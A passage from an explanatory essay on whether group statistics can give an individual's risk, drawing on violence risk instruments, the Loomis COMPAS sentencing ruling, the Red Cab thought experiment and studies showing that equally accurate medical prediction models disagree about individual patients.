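Both women are uncertain about the proportion of Denver pennies in a jar, and both can give an interval for it. For the next penny, each has a single price, the average of the proportions she considers possible. If Mary thought jar 5 was equally likely to contain 27% or 44% Denver pennies, she would pay 35.5 cents and would not need a second interval for the penny itself.

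Each penny already has its mint mark, so the jars resemble the group whose outcomes are certain. Mary's prices can still be useful. But she knows only which jar a penny is in, whereas a psychologist who has interviewed an offender knows much more about him than his category. Like Sam's neighbor, the psychologist may be unable to judge the offender exchangeable with the 116.

Mossman and Sellke instead use the group's interval to show when better data might change a decision. Suppose a law allowed preventive confinement only for people whose risk was above 50%. The interval for category 5 is entirely below 50%, so a more precise rate would probably not change the decision. If the threshold were 40%, it would fall inside the interval, and a larger study might put category 5's rate above it. Mossman and Sellke say it would still be sensible to act on the best available estimate, 35%.

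### Hart and Cooke's later position

In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (2013), Hart and Cooke dropped Wilson's formula and used logistic regression to build a new instrument from data on 90 male sex offenders. It separated high-risk from low-risk offenders about as well as established instruments do. The forensic psychologist Karen Franklin reports in *Showdown looming over predictive accuracy of actuarials* (2013) that 33% of the high-risk group reoffended, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. But the intervals around individual estimates were so wide that only one of the 90 men had a predicted risk significantly above the overall reoffending rate of 18%.

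These were genuine confidence intervals, but Imrey and Dawid point out that each was for the average risk of everyone with a particular score. They were wide because only 16 of the 90 men had reoffended. Ten times as much data of the same kind would have made them roughly a third as wide. Even a very narrow interval would not show how much men with the same score differed.

Hart and Cooke concluded that, without major advances in understanding the causes of violence, violence risk instruments can't estimate a person's probability of violence with reasonable precision. They attributed this to a fundamental uncertainty about individuals that no new statistical procedure would remove. They recommended, in passages Franklin quotes, that evaluators stop giving specific probabilities and use the scientific literature flexibly, considering "the totality of circumstances" in each case. Franklin adds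 that a precise percentage can prejudice a jury, and that a clinician who sees the score first may interpret everything else in light of it.

Much of this does not depend on the disputed intervals. An instrument with a dozen items leaves out a great deal about a person, and a percentage can look more authoritative than it is. But anyone who insists on a narrow interval for individual risk has to reject the flexible approach too, because, as Imrey and Dawid observe, no method of risk assessment can supply one. A clinician who considers all the circumstances also sees only one outcome for each offender, and usually doesn't state a probability that anyone could check.

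Imrey and Dawid argue that risk assessment can be useful without precise individual risks. If an instrument separates groups with high and low rates of violence, and courts confine more people from the high-rate group and fewer from the low-rate group, both violence and unnecessary confinement will fall, even though nobody will be able to say which of those confined would have reoffended.

### Criticisms that survive

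Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use these instruments, and they list several objections that their argument does not refute. One is that samples are often small. All nine offenders in category 9 reoffended, but the group's interval extends down to 70%. Hart, Michie and Cooke had also noticed that the group intervals overlapped so much that the nine categories amounted to only three distinct levels of risk.

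To address the overlap, Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to all nine categories, assuming that the log-odds of reoffending rise by the same amount at each step. This narrows the interval for category 5 to 27–35% and produces five distinct levels. But the narrower intervals depend on that assumption, and the interval for category 9 is 76–89%, even though everyone sampled in that category reoffended. Intervals also tend to be too narrow when researchers calculate them from the same data they used to choose the instrument's items.

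A larger sample from Ontario would not show whether the rates apply elsewhere. Rossegger and colleagues followed 206 violent offenders in the Swiss canton of Zurich for seven years, using a design close to the original study's. The VRAG still ranked people fairly well. A randomly chosen reoffender had a 72% chance of being in a higher category than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. But only 18% of the Zurich offenders committed another violent offense, compared with 31% in Ontario. In five of the nine categories, including category 5, the published rate was higher than the Swiss data could plausibly support. The average error was 21 percentage points.

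An instrument can rank people well and still give the wrong rates. If the odds of reoffending in every category were half as high in another country as in Ontario, the rates in categories 4, 5 and 6 would be about 9%, 21% and 28% instead of 17%, 35% and 44%. The order would be the same, but a parole board that relied on the published percentages would overestimate everyone's risk.

The problem also arises within Canada. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, tested a newer version on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. It ranked them well by risk but substantially overestimated how likely they were to be violent. A psychologist in Zurich or Alberta who knows these results has a reason not to judge a local offender exchangeable with the men from Penetanguishene.

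Different instruments may also place the same man in different risk groups, and there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them. This is the reference class problem again, since each instrument compares him with people who share a different set of his attributes. Imrey and Dawid also mention that rates can become outdated as a society grows more or less violent, and that discrimination can be built into a formula's predictions.

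### Statistical and clinical prediction

Courts that reject a statistical score still have to assess risk, so the accuracy of the alternatives matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with expert judgment in a 1954 book. According to Imrey and Dawid, half a century of research since then, covering many areas of health and behavior, shows that statistical predictions usually match or outperform those of expert clinicians. They suggest that people may be too ready to fit what they see into a story.

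They also warn against judging the two methods by anecdotes. Cases where a clinician noticed something the formula missed are likely to become well known, while clinicians' mistakes attract less attention. The people a formula protects may never be identified, because nobody knows who would otherwise have become a victim.

For violence in particular, the evidence was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that no existing review had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many had used court or administrative decisions in place of clinicians' judgments.

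Viljoen and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025). They combined 31 studies that had directly tested both the tools and unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores were significantly better at predicting violent offending and offending of any kind.

This result does not count against everything Hart and Cooke recommend. Franklin objects that beating unstructured judgment is little achievement, because few forensic psychologists still rely on it. In the main alternative, *structured professional judgment*, a clinician considers a fixed list of risk factors but decides how to weigh them. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* describes a review that found no significant difference in accuracy between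 this method and statistical formulas.

In the same review, 41% of the people whom the tools rated as high risk went on to commit violence, and 91% of those rated as low risk did not. The 41% would be a failure only if "high risk" meant "will be violent". In a group with a true rate of 41%, we should expect most people not to commit violence.

Clinicians sometimes know something that should change a score. Imrey and Dawid doubt that many people would want an assessor to ignore a brain lesion or a physical incapacity because the formula omits it. Mossman agrees that factors outside an instrument can matter, but says that anyone who adjusts its estimates should have to prove that the adjustments improve on the score alone.

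Mossman also shares some readers' objections to laws that use the principles of rational betting to decide whom to confine. He regards these as moral and legal objections, which would still apply if every interval were narrow.

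## A sentencing court: State v. Loomis and the warning about group data

Writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) held that judges may consider risk scores at sentencing, within limits. She also required a written warning that the scores come from data about groups.

### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

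Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on three scales: pretrial risk, risk of reoffending, and risk of violent reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

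Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing in part that he had a right to a sentence based on his own charges and character, and that the judge had sentenced him partly on group data. His expert witness, David Thompson, compared COMPAS to the methods insurers use to rate groups of drivers. Thompson added that the judge didn't know whether the people COMPAS compared Loomis with came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

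### How the court answered him

Bradley accepted much of this and agreed that a sentence determined by the score would be open to constitutional challenge. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had itself written in its user guide that risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level". But Bradley rejected Loomis's claim, reasoning that a judge who considers the score along with other factors has more complete information for an individualized sentence. On this view, a judge must individualize the sentence but can use some information that is not specific to the defendant.

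The court then barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must support the sentence with reasons independent of the score. Judges may use scores to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, or to set conditions such as drug testing.

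The first two limits are hard to apply because the court also let judges treat the score as one factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe. When the choice is between prison and probation, a judge who decides that supervision would not be safe has in effect decided on prison.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without the score. The court therefore did not have to consider a sentence that a score had changed, although Bradley defended the score as useful information. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that few answers were available when the justices asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked.

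The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include five warnings:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- Because the scores come from group data, they can identify "groups of high-risk offenders" but not "a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
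- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on people in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. Lu (2025) writes in *Predicting Future Criminals* that precedent on the constitutional limits of these tools is still "relatively limited", and that *Loomis* remains the foundation, although it is only a state decision.

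### The warning on each reading

For a Frequentist, the second warning is a reminder that the score describes a group of people whose individual risks may differ. But the data don't fully support its wording. If everyone with a high score had the same high risk, the score would identify particular high-risk individuals, and as with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, one outcome per person can't rule that out. It would be more accurate to warn judges that nobody knows how much risk varies among people with the same score.

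The warning also gives a judge no reason to raise or lower her estimate of Loomis's risk. If she knew only that the class was mixed, she would have no more reason to think his risk was below the class's rate than above it. If she ignored the score and used the rate for all defendants instead, she would still be using a group rate, probably from a more mixed group.

According to Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017), algorithms such as COMPAS cannot make predictions about individual defendants at all, because they use group statistics. A Personalist would disagree, since if she knew only a defendant's score, she could adopt the rate for that score as her own probability. (She would need the rate itself, since a rating of eight out of ten is not a probability.)

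A sentencing judge is rarely in that position. She has read the file, heard the lawyers and seen the defendant, and she may know something relevant that sets him apart from other people with his score. The warning about group data doesn't help her decide whether what she knows sets him apart. Bradley comes closer to addressing this when she quotes Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account.

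It can be hard to decide which circumstances matter. The department explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offense. Bradley presents this as an example of how group data can be misunderstood. But the score may be right, just as an insurer may be right to charge a teenager who has never had an accident more than an older driver. A clean record for violence is a reason to lower the figure only if people with that score and no violent offenses are later violent less often than others with the same score, which researchers could check.

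A judge can also count the same evidence twice. The trial judge said that COMPAS had reinforced what Loomis's history already suggested. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so the score's agreement with the judge is weaker evidence than it seems. The assessment recorded that Loomis had been arrested twelve times, had four new charges or arrests while on probation, and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole.

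Suppose 30% of all defendants reoffend, compared with 60% of those with a record like Loomis's and 60% of those with his score. If the score only reflects the record, the judge's probability should stay at 60%. If the score came from entirely separate evidence, the odds calculation used for Karl's examination would raise her probability to 84%. Because Northpointe keeps the weights secret, a judge cannot work out how much of the score is new information.

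### What a judge could do with the warning

The warning about group data would apply equally to an excellent instrument and a worthless one, so it can't help a judge tell them apart. It also applies to a judge's own belief that people with long records tend to reoffend, since that belief comes from other people's cases.

No study could remove the warning about group data, but some of the other warnings might not be true of a different tool, which makes them more useful. A judge who learns that nobody has checked COMPAS in Wisconsin has a specific reason to doubt that a local defendant is exchangeable with the national sample. Bradley expected the list to change, and wrote that once someone had done a Wisconsin study, courts could remove this caution or explain the results.

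That warning might still stop a judge from treating "high risk" as an observation about Loomis himself. The court could have gone further and told judges to ask what facts they know about the defendant that the score leaves out, and what evidence they have that those facts matter.

### Evidence about a pattern and evidence about a person

Legal scholars call the step from group data to one case "G2i", short for "group to individual". Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, examine how courts should handle this step in expert testimony. They received comments from a committee that included Dawid and Imrey.

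Faigman and colleagues distinguish *framework evidence*, which describes a general pattern, from *diagnostic evidence*, which applies the pattern to a particular case. A framework expert might testify that women with certain risk factors who have no mammogram by age 40 have a given chance of developing cancer within five years. A diagnostic expert would state Ms. Jones's chance of getting cancer, based on everything the expert knows about her.

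A court should admit diagnostic evidence only if the framework behind it is sound, but a sound framework does not guarantee that anyone can apply it to individuals. Research shows, for example, that witnesses are on average less accurate when identifying someone of another race. Faigman and colleagues would let an expert tell a jury this, but not that a particular witness was mistaken, or even that the witness had a 27% chance of being right. Psychologists have no established procedure for judging single identifications, and they don't get enough feedback on the accuracy of such judgments to improve at making them.

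Courts have been inconsistent about group data. In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, they usually require proof that a chemical can cause the disease in people exposed to similar doses before they consider whether it made the plaintiff ill. But a North Carolina court upheld a decision to exclude an eyewitness expert who had not interviewed the witnesses in the case, even though most researchers in the field say their science can't be used to assess an individual witness.

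Predictions of reoffending are especially hard to check. If an expert calls an offender high risk and the court agrees, it may lock him up, and then nobody learns whether he would have reoffended if released.

The claim that Loomis fits a pattern could mean that he has the attributes that define the group. He could check this, as Bradley pointed out, because the assessment listed 21 questions about his history and their answers. The claim could also mean that his own risk equals the group's rate, which he could not check.

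Faigman and colleagues give a sample result from Classification of Violence Risk, the program used in hearings about psychiatric confinement, without stating the named person's own chance of violence. They write that between 20 and 32% of people with the same score as him can be expected to commit a violent act in the next several months, with a best estimate of 26%. This is framework evidence together with one fact about the person, his score. An expert who testified that he had a 26% chance of becoming violent would be giving diagnostic evidence, and would have to meet either the Frequentist's condition or the Personalist's to defend it.

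The psychologists Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida reject this sharp distinction. They argue that scientists apply general knowledge to particular circumstances all the time, and that a qualified expert may give an opinion about an individual case as long as it is a probability. A Personalist would agree that the expert can have a probability for the individual case. But if the expert knows only the research, that probability will be the group's rate, and jurors who have watched the witness testify may have good reason to use a different one. Faigman and colleagues think jurors who have heard the framework evidence can move from the group's rate to the individual case themselves.

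Their proposals concern what a jury may hear at trial. Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so Loomis could not have used those rules to exclude his risk score.

### Sixty percent of the cabs

Some philosophers object to relying on a group rate alone, even when nobody disputes the probability. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) describes a hypothetical case in which a taxi weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs. Smith to swerve into a parked car, breaking both her legs. She could not see the taxi's color. Six of the ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and four to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible seems to be 60%. A civil court requires only that her claim be more probable than not, but most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay on this evidence. According to the philosopher Ross, psychologists have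 confirmed this reluctance among ordinary people.

Thomson then considers a more serious case, in which two men independently shoot at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%, but Thomson expects readers to be at least as uncomfortable about convicting him of murder as they were about the earlier case.

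In her view, these cases lack *individualized evidence*, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain why. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, that would help explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the cabs in town has no such connection to the crash.

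Thomson does not object to statistics as such. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the refusal to hire a particular applicant. She also accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. Her concern, in the words of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a correct verdict should not be "just luck".

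Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replies that the real problem is how little confidence we should have in the 60%. He imagines an inspector who may reject a shipment of light bulbs if more than 4% are defective. The inspector would find a 6% defect rate if 3 of the 50 bulbs in the first box were bad, or if 60 bulbs in a random sample of 1,000 were bad, but only the larger sample would be a good reason to send the shipment back.

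In the cab case, the missing information is the companies' accident rates and usual routes. If Green Cab's drivers caused accidents twice as often as Red Cab's, the probability that Red Cab was responsible would fall to 6/14, or 43%, and Mrs. Smith should lose. If all the further evidence left the probability at 60%, Schmalbeck would be more confident in holding Red Cab liable, although the evidence would still be statistical. He also points out that if Red Cab does not pay, Mrs. Smith bears the cost of an accident that was certainly not her fault.

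On this reply, the case is a reference class problem, because a company's share of the cabs on the road may differ from its share of the cabs that cause accidents. The reply works less well for the shooting, because it is harder to think of ordinary background facts that would change the 95% much, though Schmalbeck also doubts that figure.

Thomson's cases concern who caused a past harm, whereas the judge in Loomis was partly concerned with what Loomis might do in the future. A future crime can't have caused today's evidence. But if whatever had led Loomis to fail on supervision was still present, it could also lead him to reoffend, so his failures might count as individualized evidence in Thomson's sense, while the reoffending rate among other people with his score would not. On Schmalbeck's argument, the court should instead ask how well anyone knew that rate and whether it held in Wisconsin.

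## An ovarian tumour: models that agree about groups and disagree about a patient

Statisticians usually try to estimate a rate more precisely by collecting more cases. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps a single patient. They trained tens of thousands of models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then compared the estimates for the same 100 women. With enough data, models built in the same way nearly agreed about each woman. Models built in different ways often disagreed widely, even though on average they distinguished malignant from benign tumours equally well.

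A doctor could use such a model to decide whether to refer a woman to a surgeon who specializes in gynecological cancer. Barreñada and colleagues take her estimated risk to be the rate of cancer among women with the same predictor values, so it is an individualized risk in Imrey and Dawid's sense. They add that truly individual risks do not exist, because a person belongs to an infinite number of groups. But the reference class problem shows only that the data don't single out one group for her, which leaves open whether she has a risk of her own.

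### Why a risk estimate is uncertain

Barreñada and colleagues distinguish four sources of uncertainty:

- *Chance.* Two women with the same values on every predictor in the best possible model may still have different outcomes.
- *Estimation.* Two random samples of patients from the same hospital produce somewhat different models, even if the analyst uses the same method on both.
- *Model choice.* The analyst has to choose a type of model, its predictors and its settings.
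- *Applicability.* Hospitals differ in how they measure things and in which patients they treat, so a model from one hospital may not suit another.

"Chance" here covers whatever the best model's predictors leave out. The name is odd because a tumour is already malignant or benign when the doctor scans it, just as Mossman's pennies had a mint mark before anyone drew them. The other three sources of uncertainty reflect ignorance of what the best possible model is. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from estimation.

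Analysts also differ in their knowledge and habits. In *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026) gives the example of 29 teams who received the same soccer data and were asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. One team estimated that these players had slightly lower odds of a red card (an odds ratio of 0.89), and another that they had nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

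### Building the 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues had records of 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015. They set aside 100 of them as a test set and trained models on the others, and on patients from hospitals in Rome and Malmö. Every model used the same six predictors: the woman's age, the size of the tumour, the proportion of it that was solid, the level of the protein CA125 in her blood, whether she had tumours on both ovaries, and whether the scan showed blood flow in small projections within the tumour.

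Their preferred method was a logistic regression that let the effects of the four numerical predictors follow curves. By a standard calculation it needed at least 359 patients, so a training sample of 400 was large enough by the usual criteria. They then varied three things:

- They used 33 modeling methods. Of these, 27 were forms of logistic regression and six combined many decision trees. Some of the regressions used a woman's exact age, for example, while others used only whether she was above the median age.
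- They prepared the data in six ways, measuring size by diameter or by volume and handling missing CA125 values in one of three ways.
- They took the training patients from one of the three hospitals.

This makes 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 ways to build a model. For each one, they drew 100 random training samples, which gave 59,400 models and the same number of risk estimates for each woman in the test set. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had 10,000 patients, so they used software to generate 100,000 artificial patients per hospital, with statistical patterns much like those of the real patients.

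### How far the estimates disagreed

Barreñada and colleagues measured disagreement about each woman in two ways. The *95% range* is the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the models' estimates of her risk. If those percentiles are 0.04 and 0.43, her range is 0.39. *Decision uncertainty* is the share of models that disagree with the majority about whether her risk is above 10%, which doctors commonly use as the threshold for treating an ovarian tumour as suspicious. If 30 models out of 100 put her above 10% and 70 put her below, her decision uncertainty is 30%. The highest possible value is 50%.

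The table gives averages over the 100 women. The rows for data preparation and hospital use the preferred form of logistic regression.

| What varies between models | Estimates per woman | 95% range, 400 training patients | 95% range, 10,000 training patients | Decision uncertainty, 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 100 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Modeling method only | 33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 5% |
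| Data preparation only | 6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4% |
| Hospital only | 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Everything | 59,400 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 11% |

Larger samples nearly eliminated the disagreement that came from the choice of training sample, but had little effect on disagreement from other sources. Even with 10,000 training patients, one woman's risk estimates had a 95% range of 0.99, almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. The 8% figure for hospitals means that, for about a quarter of the women, one hospital's model disagreed with the other two about which side of the threshold the woman's risk was on.

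These disagreements hardly show in the usual measures of performance. The standard measure of *discrimination* is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without. Its average was 0.92 or 0.93 at every sample size, whether or not the models differed in method, data and hospital. (The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide scored 0.72 on this measure in Zurich.) The average calibration index, which runs from 0 (estimated risks match observed rates) to 1 (the worst score), stayed between 0.09 and 0.11.

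Barreñada and colleagues also calculated *relative utility*, which measures how much a model improves decisions. A threshold of 10% implies that missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary referrals. In the test set, 49 women had cancer and 51 did not, so referring everyone would be better than referring no one. Relative utility is 0 for a model that does no better than referring everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The median for models trained on 10,000 patients was 0.18, equivalent to sparing 9 of the 51 women an unnecessary referral without missing any cancers. A model that spared 18 women but missed one cancer would have the same score.

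### More patients, same choice of class

As the training sample grows, a model's prediction for a woman approaches the rate in the group the model places her in. A model that records only whether a woman is above the median age places women of 52 and 85 in the same group, while a model that uses exact age can approach the rate for a narrower group. The two models can therefore predict different risks for the same woman, however large the sample.

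The same is true of hospitals. About 23% of the training tumors from Malmö were malignant, compared with 37% from Leuven and 50% from Rome. If women with the same six characteristics have different cancer rates in Malmö and Rome, models trained in those cities can each be accurate for their own hospital and disagree about a woman in Leuven. So the analyst was still choosing a reference class, even though the predictors were fixed. Changing the predictors would probably have increased the disagreement, and as with Sam, no list of predictors would be complete.

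Other features of the study may exaggerate the disagreement. A doctor in Leuven could ignore the models from Rome and Malmö, though a hospital without its own model has to use one from elsewhere. Some of the 594 methods were also poor. Barreñada and colleagues note that researchers often split a measurement into two categories needlessly, although experts discourage it. One way of handling missing CA125 values fills each gap with the median for patients with the same diagnosis, which a doctor could not do for a patient not yet diagnosed.

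With 10,000 training patients, the models' discrimination ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and using some of them was worse than referring everyone. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because some models are better than others, but a test set of 100 women is too small to rank them reliably.

The artificial patients also limit what the study shows about large samples. Software generated them from about a thousand real records per hospital, so 10,000 of them contain no more information about real women than those records. The fall in the 95% range to 0.04 shows that the models converged on the pattern in the artificial data, which may differ from that in real patients. With 400 patients, real data gave the same average range of 0.46, so the disagreement at that size does not depend on the artificial data.

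The 95% range measures how much a woman's estimated risk depends on the analyst's choices. It is not a margin of error for her individual risk, because Imrey and Dawid showed that one outcome per person isn't enough to calculate such a margin. Even if every model gave her 8%, they could all be leaving out the same important fact about her.

### Heart disease and medical images

Researchers have found similar disagreement elsewhere in medicine. A *polygenic risk score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease. In *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues calculated 50 coronary artery disease scores for 171,095 Americans, then excluded two that were negatively associated with the disease. The remaining 48 performed about equally well across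 the population, but 84% of people were in the top fifth for risk on at least one score and in the bottom fifth on at least one other.

That figure depends partly on what counts as performing equally well. Abramowitz and colleagues tested each score in a model that also included age and sex, and treated two scores as equivalent if their performance differed by no more than 0.02 on each of two measures. This margin was wide enough to include both weak and strong scores. Narrowing it to 0.005 left only five scores and removed much, but not all, of the disagreement. The average agreement between scores was 0.73 for those five, compared with 0.35 for all 48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

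*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment* (2026) included doctors' usual information by combining each of 16 equivalent scores with SCORE2-OP, a European calculator of heart disease risk, for 4,137 people. Of these people, 54.6% were low risk with one score and high risk with another. Errors in measuring blood pressure changed people's categories far less often.

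Nearly all the predictive power of the 16 scores came from the genetic information they shared. The disagreements between them were about as large as chance would produce, and people with conflicting scores had no distinctive characteristics. This differs from the case of Rome and Malmö, where two models may each be right about a different group. Most of the difference between these genetic scores seems to be noise, so a patient with conflicting scores has little reason to think that each reflects something real about her.

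Calculators that use no genetic data can disagree too. In *Clinically Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* (2026), 14,387 workers were at high risk according to SCORE2 but not REGICOR, and only 1,230 were at high risk according to both. These counts don't show that the two calculators are equally accurate, so one may suit Spanish workers better.

Models can disagree even when they use the same method and the same training data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks, in sets of 50, to diagnose medical images. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, the differences in accuracy within a set were almost never statistically significant. But the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all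 agree ranged from 1.2%, in one set trained on blood cells, to 50%, in one trained on breast ultrasounds.

Unanimity among 50 networks is a strict standard, since one different answer breaks it. When there are few test images, networks can also be "statistically indistinguishable" despite large differences in accuracy, which varied by as much as 16 percentage points in one set for breast ultrasounds. Still, for some patients the diagnosis would depend on a random number unrelated to them. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several networks and sending an image to a human expert when they disagree. This would not catch every mistake, because all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer on some images.

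### Whether to use a model whose figures are unstable

Barreñada and colleagues expect their results to make people skeptical of prediction models, but they argue that a model is worth using if decisions based on it improve outcomes across the population, even if its estimates for individuals are unstable. They accept that two models may be equally useful even though one would lead to treatment for a particular patient and the other would not.

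This is persuasive to a patient who does not yet know her own figures. If a hospital's model finds as many cancers as referring everyone would, with fewer unnecessary referrals, a woman who knows only that she will be a patient there should want the hospital to use it. If the hospital rejected the model because its figures are unstable, she would not get a more stable figure. Her doctor would have to rely on judgment or a fixed rule, and two doctors might also disagree about her.

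The argument is weaker once she has two figures. Suppose model A gives her a 6% risk and model B gives her 14%, and the models are equally useful across the population. That is a reason to use either model, but it gives her no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

Nor does equal usefulness make the disagreement harmless. Suppose that, among 1,000 women, model A would refer 50 whom model B would not, and model B would refer a different 50. If 5 women in each group have cancer, referring a group would find 5 cancers at the cost of 45 unnecessary referrals. Counting one cancer as nine referrals, the hospital would gain nothing by referring either group, so its choice of model would hardly matter. But if 15 women in each group have cancer, the two models are still equally useful, and each misses 15 cancers that the other would find. The hospital should then refer both groups. (Computer scientists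 have developed procedures that use such disagreements to correct the models.)

A woman may also weigh the options differently from the guideline. If she would want the operation at any risk above 3%, estimates between 4% and 43% all lead to the same decision. If she would want it only above 20%, her decision could depend on which model is used. Barreñada and colleagues therefore want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients. They write that doctor and patient can make a personalized decision together even though the risk estimate is not personalized.

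Steyerberg, who co-authored the study, agrees that decisions are better with individualized estimates than without them, but warns that testing whether a model is right for every combination of patient characteristics is "usually utopic". Steyerberg suggests telling patients roughly how many similar people an estimate rests on. From that number, a woman with an unusual combination of characteristics could see that her estimate has little data behind it, but not how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

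### What a doctor means by a 10% risk

When a doctor tells a patient that she has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years, philosophers disagree about what this means. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that doctors usually treat such a risk as a propensity, a physical tendency in the patient. When they say that a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) reduces her risk of a heart attack, they mean that the drug changes something in her body, not in the doctor's beliefs.

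Fuller objects that heart attacks result from biological mechanisms, such as a fatty deposit that ruptures and causes a clot, and it is not obvious that these involve any real chance. Even if patients do have propensities, a group's rate may be far from most of its members' propensities. Medical studies also don't measure propensities. If a die has 100 faces and three are gray, we can learn its tendency to land gray by examining the die. A study is more like an urn in which three of the 100 balls are gray. We get the 3% probability of having drawn a gray ball from the contents of the urn, without examining the ball.

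Fuller proposes that the number should express a *credence*, or degree of belief. In a chart that the Mayo Clinic uses to explain statins, 3 in 100 low-risk people have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and 2 in 100 with it. On Fuller's reading, a doctor who has only this evidence should be 3% confident that an untreated patient will have a heart attack and 2% confident that a treated one will. The doctor can compare these credences without assuming that the drug prevents exactly one heart attack per 100 people, since it might prevent three and cause two others.

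This is close to the Personalist's view, though Fuller means the credence a doctor ought to have, which may differ from the one a particular doctor has. It also needs something like the Personalist's condition, because Fuller assumes that the doctor has no independent evidence about the patient. A doctor with such evidence could start from the group's rate and adjust it, as Sam's neighbor did after noticing his weight loss.

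Devanesan (2023) opens *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a published response, with the stroke example and replies that calling the 10% a credence doesn't settle which evidence should determine it. The argument follows Hájek's in holding that consistency alone would permit absurd beliefs, and that a doctor who bases a credence on observed rates has to choose a reference class. If a patient has diabetes and is an athlete, calling the risk a credence doesn't give the doctor a way to combine the two groups' rates.

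Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Doctors may know how each works alone, but the effects could add up, cancel out or do harm together. Devanesan concludes that, without evidence about how the drugs interact, a doctor could not rationally adopt any credence. A Personalist would disagree. Suppose a doctor thinks the drugs are equally likely to help each other, making the patient's risk 3%, or to interact badly, making it 15%. The doctor's probability is then 9%, but a colleague with a different opinion about the interaction could reasonably give another number.

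Fuller and Devanesan are partly answering different questions. Fuller explains what kind of thing the 10% is, while Devanesan asks why it should be 10% rather than 4% or 43%. Fuller admits that part of the problem "remains unresolved", because the credence equals a fact about a population and does not reflect facts particular to the patient. The ovarian study shows how much this can matter, since a doctor in Leuven who accepts Fuller's view still has to decide which of the 59,400 estimates to believe.

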